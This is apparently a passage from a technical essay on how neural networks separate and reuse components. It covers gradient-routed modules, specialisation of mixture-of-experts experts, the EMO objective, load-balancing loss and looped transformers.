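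An older method, DEMix, gives each subject its own feedforward networks, with no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had much less text than others, because every module had to learn basic language structure from its own data. The successful methods separate only a small part of the network, which keeps the benefits of reuse that complete separation loses.

### Unlabelled text finds existing parts

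These experiments also provide some of the best evidence that training reuses components the model has already learned. Cloud and colleagues directed the gradient from the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The output directions for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely aligned with that entry, although the researchers had not directed the gradients from those words there. They call this effect absorption. Once a component has learned something useful, it reduces the error on related text, which leaves less error to train a copy elsewhere.

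Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with a small part of the network reserved for Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so these 144 million tokens could train any weights. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled text had mostly trained the part that already handled Spanish. In models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, the share of the unlabelled Spanish that leaked into other weights fell as model size increased.

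When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their text, their modules still captured most of the restricted knowledge. With the modules switched off, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained on everything except the labelled restricted text.

This resembles the neural race, in which a new task receives a much larger gradient through machinery that is already strong. Here too, it matters whether the gradient can reach that machinery. DEMix, which activates only one module per layer at a time, did not show absorption. The experimenter chose where the part would form, but ordinary gradients otherwise shaped it. Pressure toward reuse can thus help create a separate part, as long as the texts that reuse it belong to the same subject.

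### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts by design, but their designers don't normally specify what each expert should learn. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense. They trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, using between one and 64 neurons.

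Probes usually needed more neurons in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, where a single neuron was often nearly enough. The gap was larger for models that activate one expert in 16 than for one that activates one in four. Part of the gap may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, and they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

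They then used a language model to describe each expert from the text where it contributed most, and a second to test whether the description picked out new examples. Most descriptions did well on this test. One expert in OLMoE, an openly available model, closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. Another promotes words found in patents, and one in a Qwen3 model responds to text about Iran's administrative geography.

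Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without descriptions. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the expert's distribution matches the average, and a score near 1 means it handles tokens the other experts don't. They calculated one score for the tokens an expert receives and another for the tokens it makes more likely.

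In the late layers of OLMoE, the output score was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. The gap is evidence for this, even though finer clusters almost always give a higher score because merging clusters can only hide differences. If an expert promoted all the tokens in a broad cluster in their usual proportions, dividing that cluster would not raise the expert's score.

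An expert can have several such specialities. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert serves a scattered collection of small, possibly unrelated topics. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down activations into about a million features, and found that in every layer more than half of these features had exactly one dominant expert, which could differ between features. These findings are compatible because a feature can belong mainly to one expert while that expert serves hundreds of unrelated features. Deleting such an expert would damage many abilities at once.

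The experts' specialities also don't have to match human categories. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we shouldn't expect them to unless developers add an explicit objective.

### Training experts to work alone

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested a training objective that encourages modularity. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, each token can use any of the experts in a layer. In EMO, the router averages its expert scores over a whole document to select a pool of experts, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, this encourages experts for the same subject to work together, without developers having to label subjects.

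Both models had 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active for each token, and were trained on a trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues tested them by keeping only the experts that the router used most for a given subject. The table gives the full models' scores in per cent, then the approximate loss in percentage points on exam questions when only some experts remain.

| | Standard model | EMO |
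|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Loss with 25% of experts | 10 | 1 |
| Loss with 12.5% of experts | 15 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model, although it scores slightly lower on four of the five groups of tests. These losses are small compared with the change in how the model can be used. The experiment tests whether a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not whether removing the group would leave other subjects intact, which separation requires.

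The standard model's experts specialised in kinds of word, such as prepositions or definite articles. A question about physics contains many kinds of word, so it needs many of these experts. EMO's experts formed groups for subjects such as health and politics. An expert for prepositions is useful in almost every document, so the standard model is closer to porby's prediction of parts with the widest possible use. EMO's added objective increases separation but loses some of that reuse, because an expert for health is useful in fewer documents.

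But developers also train standard models with a load-balancing loss, which has nothing to do with predicting tokens. Without it, an expert that receives more text early on could learn faster and attract still more, until the router relied on only a few. The usual form of this loss is

n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. Suppose a layer has eight experts, each token uses one, and the router assigns probability 1 to the expert it chooses. If the tokens of a mathematical document are divided evenly between two experts, the loss for that document is 8 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 4. If they are spread evenly over all eight, the loss is 1, the minimum. Calculating the loss on one document at a time therefore penalises having experts that specialise in mathematics.

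The loss is also 1 for four documents that each use a different pair of experts, if the developer calculates it over all four together. Wang and colleagues found that EMO needed this wider form of balancing to train stably. The standard model in their comparison appears to have used it too, and its experts still specialised in kinds of word. So local balancing can discourage experts from specialising in whole subjects, but it isn't the only reason standard models lack such experts.

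Balancing the load across experts doesn't make them specialise either, since a router that assigned tokens at random would also spread them evenly. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) therefore proposes an additional loss that favours sending inputs with similar gradient directions to the same expert. This follows the logic of the neural race, where contexts benefit from sharing a part only if they push its weights in the same direction.

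### Reusing layers at several depths

Looping a transformer increases reuse rather than separation. A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times, usually between a few layers that run only once. An ordinary transformer cannot use the same weights at two depths, which is why the models that combined facts had to store some facts twice. Removing the repeated block would affect every pass and probably almost every ability.

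Looped models reuse layers by design, so this reuse is not evidence that training favours it. Their performance can show whether reuse across depth is worthwhile, but only in a fair comparison. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models of equal depth. With two, four or eight passes, its looped models have about 61%, 41% or 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width. The eight-pass model, for example, runs four layers once and two layers eight times, which gives it 20 layers of computation with the weights of little more than six. If the layers of an ordinary model all did the same work, replacing them in this way would barely reduce performance.

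By contrast, when parameters are equal, every extra pass gives the looped model more computation. *Parcae* (2026) accounts for this by fixing both the number of parameters and the compute budget. It found that as the budget grows, increasing passes and training text together works best, instead of using all the added compute for more text. Adding passes after training also helped, but the gains levelled off.

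*Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) cites further studies in which looped models did better at equal parameters and equal compute. Its own experiments, on mixture-of-experts models, showed a trade-off between sharing layers and having enough independent weights. It recommends a repeated block that makes up 25% to 35% of the total depth. In a model that performs 24 layers of computation, that is a block of six to eight different layers rather than a single layer repeated 24 times, which suggests that the most reuse is not always best.
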